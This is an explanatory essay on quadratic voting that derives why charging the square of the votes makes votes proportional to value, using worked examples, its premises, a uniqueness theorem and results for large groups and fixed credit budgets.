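# Why quadratic voting charges the square of the votes: the marginal argument and what a fixed budget does to it

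## What quadratic voting is and what its price is meant to achieve

Quadratic voting is a method of collective decision in which people buy votes, and the total price of a person's votes is the square of their number. One vote costs one unit of whatever currency the system uses, two votes cost four, and three cost nine. A voter who cares a great deal about a question can cast many votes on it, but pays far more than a voter who casts only one. Economists devised the method for decisions in which some people have much more at stake than others, a difference that people can't express on an ordinary ballot with one vote each.

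In the simplest case, a group votes yes or no on a proposal. Each voter picks a side and a number of votes, and the side with more votes wins. Lalley and Weyl (2018) state the rule in this form in *Quadratic Voting* and let people buy any fraction of a vote, so a tenth of a vote costs a hundredth of a unit. Votes for and against cost the same. Winners and losers both pay for their votes, and the price does not depend on what anyone else buys.

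| Votes | Price of the last vote | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 |

The middle column shows what economists call the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more vote given the votes a person already has. For someone with four votes, the marginal cost of a fifth is 25 minus 16, or 9.

People sometimes misread the rule as charging n² dollars for the nth vote, rather than for all n votes together. In 2012 the New Statesman quoted the economist Steven Levitt explaining the idea with a first vote at $1, a second at $4, a third at $9 and a fourth at $16, which makes $30 for the four. Under quadratic voting, four votes cost $16 in total. Levitt's total grows roughly with the cube of the number of votes, so twenty votes cost $2,870 on his reading and $400 under the actual rule. Voters would respond differently to the two rules.

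When voters pay in money, the organizers return the revenue in equal shares. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015), a law-review article that proposes quadratic voting for democratic politics, gives the example of a town of one thousand people voting on a park. If the town collects $10,000, every resident gets $10 back, and someone who spent $9 on three votes comes out a dollar ahead. The refund hardly changes what a vote costs, because residents get back only a thousandth of what they themselves spend.

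### Unequal stakes

The same article illustrates the problem with ordinary voting using an example in which thirty people vote on a public project. Anne represents ten people who would each gain $1,600 from the project, Bruce ten who would each lose $800, and Carla ten who would each lose $400. If each person has one vote, the project fails by twenty votes to ten, even though its supporters would gain $16,000 in total and its opponents would lose only $12,000. The majority wins despite having less at stake per person, and the group misses out on a net gain of $4,000.

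The standard behind that complaint is the utilitarian choice, the outcome with the larger sum of gains and losses over all voters. That sum depends on both how many people are on each side and how much each person cares, so the standard does not favor minorities as such. If there had been seven people like Anne instead of ten, their gains would have come to $11,200, and the utilitarian choice would have been to drop the project, even though each of the seven cared just as much.

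Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, say they use the utilitarian standard because earlier researchers have studied it most, and they note that many other objectives are possible, often concerned with distribution. Measuring gains in dollars adds a complication, because a rich person will usually pay more than a poor one for the same benefit. Posner and Weyl concede that a big benefit for the richest people may not make up for even a minor harm to the poorest.

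Posner and Weyl's real-world case is Proposition 8, the ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52 percent of the vote. They suppose that the supporters who made up the margin, about eight percent of the population, would each have paid $6,000 for the ban, while the four percent whom it directly affected would each have paid $20,000 to stop it. If one more vote shifted the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, each of those supporters would buy three votes and each of those opponents ten. For every hundred Californians, that makes 24 votes for the ban and 40 against. A critic might object that people either have a right to marry or do not, regardless of what anyone would pay. Posner and Weyl reply that rights are recognized only where they have enough political or institutional support, and that gay and lesbian voters would do better under quadratic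 voting than under majority rule. This reply addresses political prospects but leaves open whether a sum of gains and losses is the right test for such a question.

The dollar figures in that case are guesses, and having to guess is a large part of the problem. Nobody can make the utilitarian choice without knowing how much people care, and asking them does not settle it, because someone willing to pay $10 for a project might as well claim $100 if the claim costs nothing. American regulators face this difficulty when they survey people on what they would pay for a public good such as cleaner air, since respondents gain nothing by answering truthfully. A price on votes makes exaggeration expensive, but the price also has to rise so that a person with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes. Charging the square of the votes is supposed to achieve this.

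### What one more vote is worth

A voter's value, written *u*, is how much better the first of two outcomes is for that voter than the second, measured in whatever voters spend on votes. It is negative if the voter prefers the second. With the project as the first outcome, Anne's value is 1,600, Bruce's is −800 and Carla's is −400. (Lalley and Weyl write the full difference as 2*u*, so their formulas differ from others by a factor of two.) Intensity is the size of the value regardless of its sign, so Bruce's intensity is 800, the same as that of a supporter who would gain $800.

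Pivotality, written *p*, is how much one more vote raises the chance that the voter's side wins. Posner and Weyl set it at one percentage point for all thirty people. Multiplying pivotality by intensity gives the marginal benefit, which is what one more vote is worth to the voter. For Anne it is a hundredth of $1,600, or $16. For Bruce it is $8, and for Carla $4.

If Anne already has seven votes, the eighth costs $15, a dollar less than it is worth to her. The ninth would cost $17, so she stops at eight. By the same reasoning, Bruce stops at four and Carla at two. The thirty ballots are as follows.

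| Voter (ten of each) | Value | Marginal benefit | Votes | Price paid | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | +$1,600 | $16 | 8 for | $64 | $28 | +$1,564 |
| Bruce | −$800 | $8 | 4 against | $16 | $28 | −$788 |
| Carla | −$400 | $4 | 2 against | $4 | $28 | −$376 |

The project passes by 80 votes to 60, as the utilitarian standard requires, and the votes are in the same ratio as the values. The price is meant to produce this proportion. The example gets this result by assuming that everyone has the same pivotality, which real voters may not have.

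The last column also shows that the refund makes up little of the losers' loss here. Posner and Weyl expect people with weak preferences to be fully compensated, and they may well be right in a case like the park, where some residents hardly care. But Carla, the mildest opponent in their own example, receives $24 more than she paid and is still $376 worse off than if the project had failed. Quadratic voting is meant to choose the outcome with the larger total value to voters, which can leave some of them unhappy with the result.

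### Money and credits

Anne's reasoning depends on each dollar being worth the same to her however much she has already spent. After spending $49 on seven votes, she minds parting with the next $15 exactly as much as she would have minded parting with her first $15. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. The voter's final position is then the value of the outcome minus the payment, both measured in the same unit. In The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a primer for general readers, the economist Steven Landsburg says the payments must be small enough that people do not feel substantially poorer and so change their minds about what their votes are worth. A $64 payment meets this condition for somebody with a comfortable bank balance, but not for somebody with $70 to last the week, who would mind losing each dollar spent on the eighth vote much more than the dollar spent on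 the first.

*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to choices among several alternatives by people with limited means. Each person transfers to the rest of the group an amount equal to the square of the support or opposition they express. As before, the aim is to reach the utilitarian choice on the condition that preferences are quasi-linear.

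Whether the condition is reasonable depends on what voters spend, which differs between the two versions of quadratic voting. In the money version, voters spend something that has a constant value outside the vote, normally cash. In the fixed-budget version, everyone receives the same number of credits, which can buy only votes. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on one question, five votes on each of four, or one vote on each of a hundred. The Democratic caucus of the Colorado House of Representatives used this version in April 2019, when its members each spread 100 tokens over 107 possible bills to settle their priorities.

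The original argument for charging the square of the votes is about votes bought with money, but most actual uses give each voter a fixed budget of credits. The main reason for the switch is fairness, since equal credits remove the advantage that wealth gives in buying votes. *Quadratic voting and the public good*, Posner and Weyl's introduction to a 2017 journal issue on the method, presents artificial currencies as a way to answer the most important criticisms while keeping many of the benefits. But a leftover dollar can buy groceries, while a leftover credit is worth only what it can do for the voter on some other question, and that varies from one voter to the next. Landsburg therefore goes too far in holding that the currency makes no difference so long as the price is quadratic.

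### Origins

Early quadratic schemes used both money and points. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, sought a way to decide how much of a public good, such as a park or a road, a government should provide when people have reason to hide what it is worth to them. Each person named an amount to add to or subtract from what the others requested, and paid a tax that rose with the square of the distance between that request and the others' average. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced money with points in an unpublished paper usually dated 1980. As Tideman and Plassmann (2016) describe the scheme in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, each citizen divides a fixed number of points among several public goods and shifts the quantity of each by the square root of the points spent on it, which amounts to paying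 the square of the shift. Glen Weyl applied the idea to yes-or-no decisions in a 2012 working paper. The next year's draft, *Quadratic Vote Buying* (Weyl 2013), credits Hylland and Zeckhauser as its inspiration but has voters pay in money and returns each person's payment to the others. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently developed a related scheme within months. Weyl then worked with the statistician Steven Lalley on the two papers of 2018. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* analyzes how strategic voters behave in large groups. The shorter paper, *Quadratic Voting*, sets out the simple case for the square and prices votes in "voice credits" that people can keep for later decisions. Lalley and Weyl assume that there are enough of these decisions, each minor enough, that a saved credit keeps a constant value. Under that assumption, the credits behave like money.

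## How the price of each vote leads to votes in proportion to value

### The price of one more vote

A person who holds *n* − 1 votes has paid (*n* − 1)² for them. Since *n* votes cost *n*² altogether, the *n*th vote costs the difference:

*n*² − (*n* − 1)² = *n*² − (*n*² − 2*n* + 1) = 2*n* − 1

The first four votes cost 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each vote costs two more than the one before it, so the tenth costs 19 and the hundredth 199. Enlarging a square of counters follows the same pattern. Going from three by three to four by four takes a row of three, a column of three and one counter in the corner, seven in total.

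Some writers use a different price list, in which the *n*th vote costs *n*. Barontini (2021), in *Quadratic Payments with constrained probabilities*, uses this version, following a 2019 primer by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The total for *n* votes is then 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or half of *n*² plus half of *n*. For large purchases, the squared part makes up nearly all of the total, which is why this version is called quadratic too.

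| Votes | Price of the last vote if the total is *n*² | Total | Price of the last vote if the *n*th costs *n* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 19 | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 20 | 39 | 400 | 20 | 210 |

The totals differ by almost a factor of two, but under both conventions the price of one more vote rises by a constant amount, two in one case and one in the other. The argument for quadratic voting depends on this constant increase. The lower prices lead everyone to buy about twice as many votes, so nobody gains an advantage.

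With whole votes, the line is slightly off from exact proportion. A fourth vote costs $7 and a second $3, which is a little more than double. Posner and Weyl attribute this one-dollar gap to the whole numbers in their example, and it disappears if people can buy any fraction of a vote. Suppose someone with three votes buys another tenth of a vote. The total price rises from 9 to 9.61, so the tenth costs 0.61, which is a rate of 6.1 per vote. A hundredth of a vote would cost 0.0601, a rate of 6.01. In general, going from *v* votes to *v* + *h* costs

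(*v* + *h*)² − *v*² = 2*vh* + *h*²

or 2*v* + *h* per vote. As the extra fraction *h* shrinks toward zero, the rate approaches 2*v*. This is the marginal cost in the continuous version, and in the language of calculus it is the derivative of *v*². Someone with twice as many votes faces exactly twice the marginal cost. The whole-vote price of 2*n* − 1 is the average of this rate over the stretch from *n* − 1 votes to *n*. For the other convention, the nearest continuous counterpart is a total price of half the square, with a marginal cost of *v*.

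### The voter's decision

If each vote raises the chance of winning by *p*, then *v* votes raise it by *pv*. Winning is worth *u* to the voter, so the votes are worth *puv* on average, and they cost *v*². The voter therefore chooses the number of votes that makes

*puv* − *v*²

as large as possible. Votes against the proposal count as negative numbers. An opponent has a negative *u* and chooses a negative *v*, so *puv* is still positive.

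This expression leaves out the chance that the voter's side would have won anyway, because the voter's purchase does not affect that chance. It also leaves out the refund. In a 2015 draft of *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl suggest paying each voter the average of what the others spent, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) uses the same refund. These refunds add up to the revenue, and no voter's refund depends on that voter's own ballot.

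To find the best number of votes, take the derivative of the expression with respect to *v*, which is *pu* − 2*v*, and set it to zero:

2*v* = *pu*, so *v* = *pu*/2

The first equation sets marginal cost equal to marginal benefit, and in the second, the number of votes the voter buys is half the marginal benefit. Since *p*/2 is fixed, votes are proportional to value.

A derivative of zero can mark a minimum as well as a maximum. Here it marks a maximum, because up to *pu*/2 another sliver of a vote is worth more than it costs, and beyond that point it costs more than it is worth. Rewriting the voter's net gain shows the same thing without calculus:

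*puv* − *v*² = (*pu*/2)² − (*v* − *pu*/2)²

The voter can't control the first term on the right. The second term subtracts a square, so the voter gains the most by making it zero, which means buying *pu*/2 votes. Buying one vote too many or too few reduces the gain by one unit, and being off by three votes reduces it by nine, regardless of the stakes.

The 2015 draft makes this argument for any smooth pricing rule under which the marginal cost of a vote keeps rising, since each voter then has a single best number of votes to buy. A flat price per vote gives no such number, because anyone who valued a vote at more than its price would keep buying as long as each extra vote remained equally likely to change the outcome.

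At the best number of votes, the votes are worth *p*²*u*²/2 to the voter and cost *p*²*u*²/4, so the voter spends half of the expected gain. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, derive the same formulas and apply them to a large election. In their example, a voter would gain $10,000 from winning, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of swinging the result. The marginal benefit of a vote is one cent, so the voter buys 0.005 votes for $0.000025. A voter with ten times as much at stake, $100,000, buys ten times as many votes (0.05) for a hundred times the payment ($0.0025).

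### Three voters, vote by vote

Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah are among the many people voting on a proposal. They pay for votes with credits that, like money, have a constant value outside the vote. One more vote is worth 4 credits to Dina, 10 to Emil and 20 to Farah.

Dina buys her first vote for 1 credit and her second for 3. She stops there because the third would cost 5, one credit more than it is worth to her. Emil buys five votes, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 credits, and turns down a sixth at 11. Farah buys ten, the last for 19, and turns down an eleventh at 21.

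| Voter | Marginal benefit | Votes | Total price | What the votes are worth | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Emil | 10 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Farah | 20 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Farah cares twice as much as Emil and five times as much as Dina, and she buys votes in the same proportion. If she had stopped at nine votes, they would have been worth 180 credits and cost 81, for a net gain of 99. Eleven votes would have been worth 220 and cost 121, again for a net gain of 99.

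If the *n*th vote cost *n* credits, the three would buy 4, 10 and 20 votes for 10, 55 and 210 credits. Under that rule the last vote each of them buys costs exactly what it is worth, and Barontini assumes that people still buy in such a case. Multiplying every price by a constant doesn't disturb the proportions either. If the total price is *k* times the square, the marginal cost is 2*kv* and the voter buys *pu*/(2*k*) votes. With *k* equal to 10, everyone whose marginal benefit is unchanged buys a tenth as many votes and spends a tenth as much. (Landsburg's primer in The Big Questions says a hundredth as many votes and the same spending, which is a slip.)

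The marginal benefits in this example are even numbers, so the whole-vote purchases match the formula. With other numbers, people have to round, so somebody with a marginal benefit of 8.5 would like 4.25 votes and buys four. The rounding never exceeds half a vote per person, which hardly matters to Farah but can leave a voter with a mild preference without any votes. Posner and Weyl illustrate their argument with people whose marginal benefits are 1/2, 1 and 6/5. If fractions are allowed, these people buy a quarter, a half and three fifths of a vote. If they could buy only whole votes, the first would buy none, the second would be indifferent between none and one, and the third would buy one.

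Such losses add up when many people care a little. If fractional votes are allowed, a thousand residents with a marginal benefit of 0.8 credits each would buy 400 votes in total, enough to defeat 39 people like Farah. If the organizers sell only whole votes and charge one credit for the first, these residents would buy none. In a large election, where marginal benefits may be a cent or less, the derivation therefore requires either fractional votes or a very small unit of price.

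### Adding up the votes

If every voter follows the formula with the same *p*, the vote total is

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ = (*p*/2)(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

The factor *p*/2 is positive, so the vote total has the same sign as the sum of the values, and the outcome is the utilitarian choice. Lalley and Weyl also prove that, under the same premises, only a quadratic pricing rule guarantees this outcome.

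Suppose pivotality is one percentage point, so that Dina's intensity is 400 credits, Emil's 1,000 and Farah's 2,000. If Dina and Emil support the proposal and Farah opposes it, their values sum to −600 and their votes sum to 2 + 5 − 10 = −3, which is −600 times half the pivotality (0.005). The proposal fails on these three ballots alone, although it would pass two to one under ordinary voting.

The organizers do not need to know *p* or anyone's value. The voters can even be wrong about *p*, as long as they all make the same mistake. If everyone believed that a vote shifted the chance of winning by two percentage points when the true figure was one, Dina, Emil and Farah would buy 4, 10 and 20 votes. They would spend too much, but the total would be −6 and the proposal would still fail.

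The sum covers only the people who vote. Kaplow and Kominers point out that if voters are unrepresentative of the population, quadratic voting makes the utilitarian choice for them, which may be wrong for everyone else. They also show how the formula could distort turnout. Suppose people voted only when their net gain, *p*²*u*²/4, exceeded the cost of taking part, and suppose those costs were spread evenly upward from zero. If one group had twice the intensity of another, four times as large a share of it would turn out, and each voter would buy twice as many votes. The group would cast eight times as many votes per member, so votes would rise with the cube of intensity. Kaplow and Kominers regard this result as interesting but of little practical importance, because the net gain in a large election is so small that hardly anyone would vote to obtain it. People who do turn out mostly have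 other reasons, such as a sense of duty, though those reasons could still bring out one side more than the other.

### The premises

For the people who do vote, the derivation relies on six premises.

1. **Voters maximize expected benefit.** Farah pays 100 credits for certain to raise her chance of winning by ten percentage points, and nine times out of ten her votes will change nothing. The formula assumes that she cares only about the average result and calculates accordingly. Kaplow and Kominers doubt that many people would do this in a large election. They expect ordinary voters to round a payment of a tiny fraction of a cent up to perhaps a dollar. In their $10,000 example, one person who did so would cast as many votes as 200 people who followed the formula.

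2. **Each voter acts alone.** Voters count only their own gains and pay only for their own votes. If two people like Emil agreed to take each other's gains into account, a vote by either would be worth 20 credits to the pair, and each would buy ten votes instead of five. Their votes would double although their values had not changed. Farah could also save money by paying a friend with no interest in the question to cast half of her ten votes, because two purchases of five votes cost 50 credits and one purchase of ten costs 100.

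3. **All voters face the same pivotality.** This is what allows *p*/2 to come out of the sum as a common factor. If Emil thought his votes were twice as likely to matter as Farah did hers, he would buy as many as she does with half as much at stake. Lalley and Weyl's analysis of strategic voters finds that pivotality is not in fact equal for all, though it is nearly so for most people in a large group.

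4. **Pivotality does not change with a voter's own purchases.** Otherwise *v* votes would not be worth *v* times as much as one. The premise can't hold without limit, since at one percentage point per vote a hundred votes would raise an even chance of winning to 150 percent. Barontini observes that accounts of quadratic payments usually take it for granted. Lalley and Weyl's 2015 draft defends it on the ground that someone with very little influence over a decision can't do much to alter the chance of a tie. Economists call the third and fourth premises together price-taking, because voters treat the number of votes it takes to shift the odds as shoppers treat the price of bread, as something their own purchases do not affect.

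5. **A unit of payment has the same constant worth to everyone.** Preferences must be quasi-linear, as Anne's were, and the units must also be comparable between people. If a credit matters twice as much to one person as to another, the same benefit is worth half as many credits to that person, who then buys half as many votes. Lalley and Weyl deal with this by assuming that credits have been distributed in a way the society considers fair, so that the sum of values in credits is what it wants to maximize.

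6. **No spending limit binds.** The derivation assumes that people can buy as many votes as they want. If Farah had only 25 credits, she would have to stop at five votes. Her ballot would then look the same as Emil's, although she cares twice as much.

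## Why the square and no other rising price

The square is only one of many pricing rules that make each vote cost more than the last. If the organizers charged the cube of the votes instead, two votes would cost 8 credits and three would cost 27. People who cared more would still buy more votes, but if all six premises hold, only the square makes the number of votes they buy proportional to how much they care.

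### Votes under other powers

Suppose *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ, where *a* can be any number above 1. A supporter then chooses the number of votes that makes *puv* − *v*ᵃ as large as possible. The marginal cost is *av*ᵃ⁻¹, and setting it equal to the marginal benefit gives

*av*ᵃ⁻¹ = *pu*, so *v* = (*pu*/*a*)ʳ, where *r* = 1/(*a* − 1)

An opponent with the same intensity buys the same number of votes on the other side. Since *p* and *a* are the same for everyone, votes are proportional to intensity raised to the power *r*. If the total price is the square of the votes, *r* is 1, so a person with four times as much at stake buys four times as many votes. If the price is the cube, *r* is one half, and the same person buys only twice as many. If the price is the votes to the power 1.5, *r* is 2, and the person buys sixteen times as many.

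The next table applies the formula to Dina, Emil and Farah, whose intensities are 400, 1,000 and 2,000 credits, and gives each person's votes as a multiple of Dina's.

| Power *a* in the price | Power *r* of intensity | Dina | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 9,537 | 9,765,625 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
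| 101 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

As *a* falls toward 1, the price approaches a flat charge per vote and *r* grows without limit. A voter with slightly more at stake can then outvote many others. A voter with 9 credits at stake outvotes three opponents with 8 each when *a* is 1.1, and about 130,000 of them when *a* is 1.01. In their 2015 draft, Lalley and Weyl prove that the votes of the single most intense voter eventually exceed those of everyone else combined. Studies of markets in which people trade votes at a flat price have reached the same result. Goeree and Zhang (2016) note in *One Man, One Bid* that such a market can leave the group much worse off than ordinary majority voting.

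When *a* is very large, any amount below one vote is almost free and any amount above it is very expensive. When *a* is 100, for example, 0.9 votes cost 0.00003 credits and 1.1 votes cost nearly 14,000. Dina would buy 0.97 votes and Farah 0.98. Everyone buys about one vote, so the side with more people wins, as in an ordinary election. Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as the best intermediate point between this majority rule and dictatorship by the voter with the most intense preference.

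### Two close votes

Suppose one person in a group of five supports a proposal with a value of +9 and the other four oppose it with a value of −2 each. The values sum to +1, so passing the proposal is the utilitarian choice. If the supporter's value is +7 instead, the sum is −1 and the proposal should fail. The table compares the supporter's votes with the opponents' combined votes, leaving out the factor common to all five.

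| Supporter's value | Sum of values | Power 1.5 | Square | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | +1 | 81 to 16, passes | 9 to 8, passes | 3 to 5.7, fails |
| +7 | −1 | 49 to 16, passes | 7 to 8, fails | 2.6 to 5.7, fails |

Only the square produces the right outcome in both rows. With the cube, votes understate the differences in how much people have at stake, so the four opponents win even when the supporter has more at stake than all of them together. With the power 1.5, votes exaggerate those differences, and the supporter wins by three to one when the opponents should have won.

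These two votes rule out every power above about 2.09, which gives the wrong outcome when the supporter is at +9, and every power below about 1.90, which gives the wrong outcome when the supporter is at +7. Closer votes narrow the range further. If the four opponents each have 20 credits at stake and the supporter has 81 in one vote and 79 in another, only powers between 1.991 and 2.009 give the right outcome both times.

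Under prices other than the square, the wrong side can win even when the total values on the two sides are far apart. Suppose one supporter values a proposal at +100 credits and eleven opponents value it at −1 each. If the price is the cube of the votes, the supporter buys 10 votes for every 11 that the opponents buy together. The proposal fails, and the group forgoes a net gain of 89 credits.

### The uniqueness theorem

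Prices do not have to be powers of the number of votes, so testing only powers cannot rule out every alternative to the square. Lalley and Weyl consider every pricing rule that meets four conditions. The rule must be differentiable, meaning that it has a marginal cost at every number of votes. It must charge the same for votes in favor as for votes against. More votes must always cost more, and the rule must be convex, meaning that the marginal cost never falls as votes increase.

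They call such a rule robustly optimal if, when voters are price-takers, the vote total has the same sign as the sum of the values for every positive pivotality, every number of voters and every combination of values. They prove that a pricing rule is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic, that is, *c*(*v*) = *kv*² for some positive constant *k*.

The formula from the previous section shows that the square gives the right outcome, since it makes the vote total a positive multiple of the sum of the values. Assuming that the marginal cost always rises, Lalley and Weyl (2017) show in *An Online Appendix to “Quadratic Voting”* how to construct, for any other rule, a group in which that rule gives the wrong outcome.

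Only a quadratic total cost has a marginal cost directly proportional to the number of votes. So under any other rule, there is some value *u* and some multiple *m* above 1 for which a voter with value *mu* does not buy exactly *m* times as many votes as a voter with value *u*. Suppose the voter with value *mu* buys more than *m* times as many, and that *n* people with value *u* face slightly fewer than *n*/*m* people with value −*mu*. The *n* people have slightly more at stake in total, but each of their opponents buys more than *m* times as many votes as each of them. In a large enough group, this excess outweighs the small difference in numbers, and the side with less at stake wins. If the voter with value *mu* instead buys fewer than *m* times as many votes, a side with slightly more than *n*/*m* such voters has more at stake in total but still loses.

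If the price is the number of votes raised to the power 1.5, a voter with twice the value buys four times the votes. The appendix's recipe then gives an example with nine people at +1 and four at −2. The values sum to +1, but the proposal fails because the votes are in the ratio 9 to 16. (Three people at +1 against one at −2 would also show this.) If the price is the cube of the number of votes, a voter with twice the value buys only 1.41 times the votes. Nine people at +1 then defeat five at −2 by a ratio of 9 to 7.1, although the values sum to −1.

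Robust optimality is a demanding standard, because a rule fails if it produces the wrong outcome in even one conceivable group. The standard suits organizers who know nothing about people's values in advance. If they knew that everyone felt equally strongly, any price in the power family would work, because all voters would buy the same number of votes and the larger side would also have the larger total value. The theorem also doesn't measure how often a rule with a power of 2.1 would produce the wrong outcome, or how large the loss would be.

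Uniqueness also depends on price-taking. In their 2015 draft, Lalley and Weyl contrast their result with Groves and Ledyard's setting, where participants know one another's preferences. Many other pricing schemes also lead to the best outcome there, though many are far more fragile than the quadratic one. Lalley and Weyl credit Hylland and Zeckhauser with the first uniqueness argument of this kind, and extend it from quantities of public goods to a single yes-or-no decision.

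### Large groups and other standards

In a large electorate, people buy very small fractions of a vote, as in Kaplow and Kominers's example, so the price of ten votes doesn't affect the result. *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris, 2021) turns this observation into a theorem about which outcome each pricing rule favors as the group grows.

Their theorem depends on the cost elasticity of the pricing rule, which is the marginal cost divided by the average cost per vote. For the square, the marginal cost is 2*v* and the average cost is *v*, so the elasticity is 2. For *v*ᵃ, the elasticity is *a* at any number of votes. For other rules, the elasticity can vary with the number of votes, and Eguia and Xefteris write κ (kappa) for its limit as the number of votes approaches zero.

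In their model, each person's wealth and preferences are drawn independently from the same distribution. Voters know this distribution but not one another's values. Each person's payment is split equally among the others, and the probability that the proposal passes rises smoothly with its lead in votes. The pricing rule must be smooth and treat both sides alike. Casting no votes must be free, the marginal cost must be zero at zero votes and positive after that, and κ must be greater than 1.

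Under these conditions, large groups almost always choose the side with the larger sum of willingness to pay, with each person's amount raised to the power

1/(κ − 1)

Under quadratic voting, the probability that a group chooses the option with the greater total willingness to pay approaches one as the group grows, for almost every distribution of wealth and values. Willingness to pay is what an outcome is worth to a person in money, so it rises with wealth as well as with how much the person cares.

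As the group grows, one more vote becomes less likely to change the result, so each voter's marginal benefit and purchases shrink toward zero. Eguia and Xefteris prove that the ratio between any two voters' chances of changing the result with one more vote also approaches one. A voter whose willingness to pay is twice another's must then stop buying at a marginal cost twice as high. For very small purchases, the marginal cost grows like the number of votes raised to the power κ − 1, so the number of votes a person buys is proportional to willingness to pay raised to the power 1/(κ − 1).

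At a price of *v*² + *v*³, the outcome can depend on how many votes people buy. For ten votes, the cubic part makes up 1,000 of the 1,100 credits. For a hundredth of a vote, the square makes up 0.0001 of the 0.000101 credits, and κ is 2. Suppose the supporter with a value of +9 and the four opponents with values of −2 vote at this price, and one more vote is worth 9 credits to the supporter and 2 to each opponent. The supporter buys 1.43 votes and the opponents buy 2.19 in total, so the proposal fails, as it would under the cube. If pivotality were a hundredth as large, one more vote would be worth 0.09 credits to the supporter and 0.02 to each opponent. The supporter would buy 0.0423 votes and the opponents 0.0394 in total, so the proposal would pass, as it should.

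Lalley and Weyl require the right outcome in every group of every size, and only the square meets that requirement. Eguia and Xefteris require that the probability of the right outcome approach one as the group grows, and every rule in their class with a κ of 2 qualifies. They give an example built from a cosine and a logarithm, whose marginal cost is not even approximately proportional to the number of votes. This rule is not robustly optimal, because it fails in some groups, but it makes the utilitarian choice in large ones. In a group of at least 10,000 people, of whom a quarter have values near +10 and the rest near −1, it does so with a probability above 99.5 percent, compared with above 99.9 percent for the square and below 0.01 percent for majority voting.

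A different κ produces a different standard. Suppose each person in a quarter of the population is willing to pay ten times as much as each person in the other three quarters. The minority wins if 10 raised to the power 1/(κ − 1) is more than three, which holds for κ below about 3.1. It therefore wins if the price is the cube of the votes but loses if the price is the fourth power.

Eguia and Xefteris (2021) give a second example in their *Online Appendix “Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms”*, where they calculate how quickly groups approach these results. Each person has a one-in-four chance of being a supporter. If the proposal passes, supporters gain either 2 or 4, depending on the case, and everyone else loses 1. On average, people lose a quarter of a unit each if supporters gain 2, and gain a quarter of a unit each if supporters gain 4. The last two columns show how often the vote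 gives the correct outcome by the rule's own standard.

| Power in the price | Supporter's gain | Result in very large groups | Match with 200 voters | Match with 4,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | passes | 68.7% | 91.5% |
| 1.5 | 4 | passes | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 2 | fails | 85.8% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4 | passes | 82.3% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 2 | fails | 98.6% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 4 | fails | 94.4% | 99.98% |

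Only the square leads to the utilitarian choice for both sizes of gain. The cube is the most reliable of the three in this example, but it meets a different standard, the sum of the square roots of the values, under which the proposal should fail in both cases.

The square is thus the right price only for organizers who want the utilitarian choice. Others can choose a power above 2 to put more weight on the number of people, or a power below 2 to put more weight on intensity. A society could also favor the status quo by charging its defenders less. If they paid half the quadratic price, each would buy twice as many votes, and a reform would need twice as much total value behind it to win.

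People who care mainly about the spread of power may choose the exponent for other reasons. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) uses the term *gamma-power voting* for schemes in which a participant's weight is their stake raised to a power between 0 and 1. If three participants have stakes of 1, 4 and 25, the largest has 83 percent of the weight when weight equals stake, 62.5 percent under the square root and 53 percent under the cube root. A lower power always spreads the weight more evenly, so the square root is not special for this purpose.

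The result for large groups also assumes that people give up nothing to take part beyond the price of their votes. If every voter also bears the same fixed burden, such as an hour of their time, then in a large enough society only those with the very highest willingness to pay take part. The outcome then reflects only their preferences under any pricing rule.

### Converting votes back into values

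Some people suspect that the exact price hardly matters, because any rising price makes voters compare costs with benefits and so reveals what the votes are worth to them. If the price is the cube of the votes, each person's votes are proportional to the square root of their intensity of preference, and squaring those votes recovers the original proportions. On this view, the square's only advantage is that it saves a step of arithmetic.

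The arithmetic is correct for someone who studies the ballots afterwards. In the group with values of +9 and −2, if one more vote is again worth 9 credits to the supporter and 2 to each opponent, the supporter buys 1.73 votes under the cube and each opponent buys 0.82. Their squares are 3 and 0.67, which are in the ratio 9 to 2. A researcher measuring intensities could therefore use almost any price with a rising marginal cost, as long as the voters expected the ordinary count to decide the result. The price would still affect the measurement's precision. If people had to buy whole votes at the cubic price, Dina would buy one, Emil two and Farah three. Squaring these gives 1, 4 and 9, but their intensities are in the ratio 1 to 2.5 to 5.

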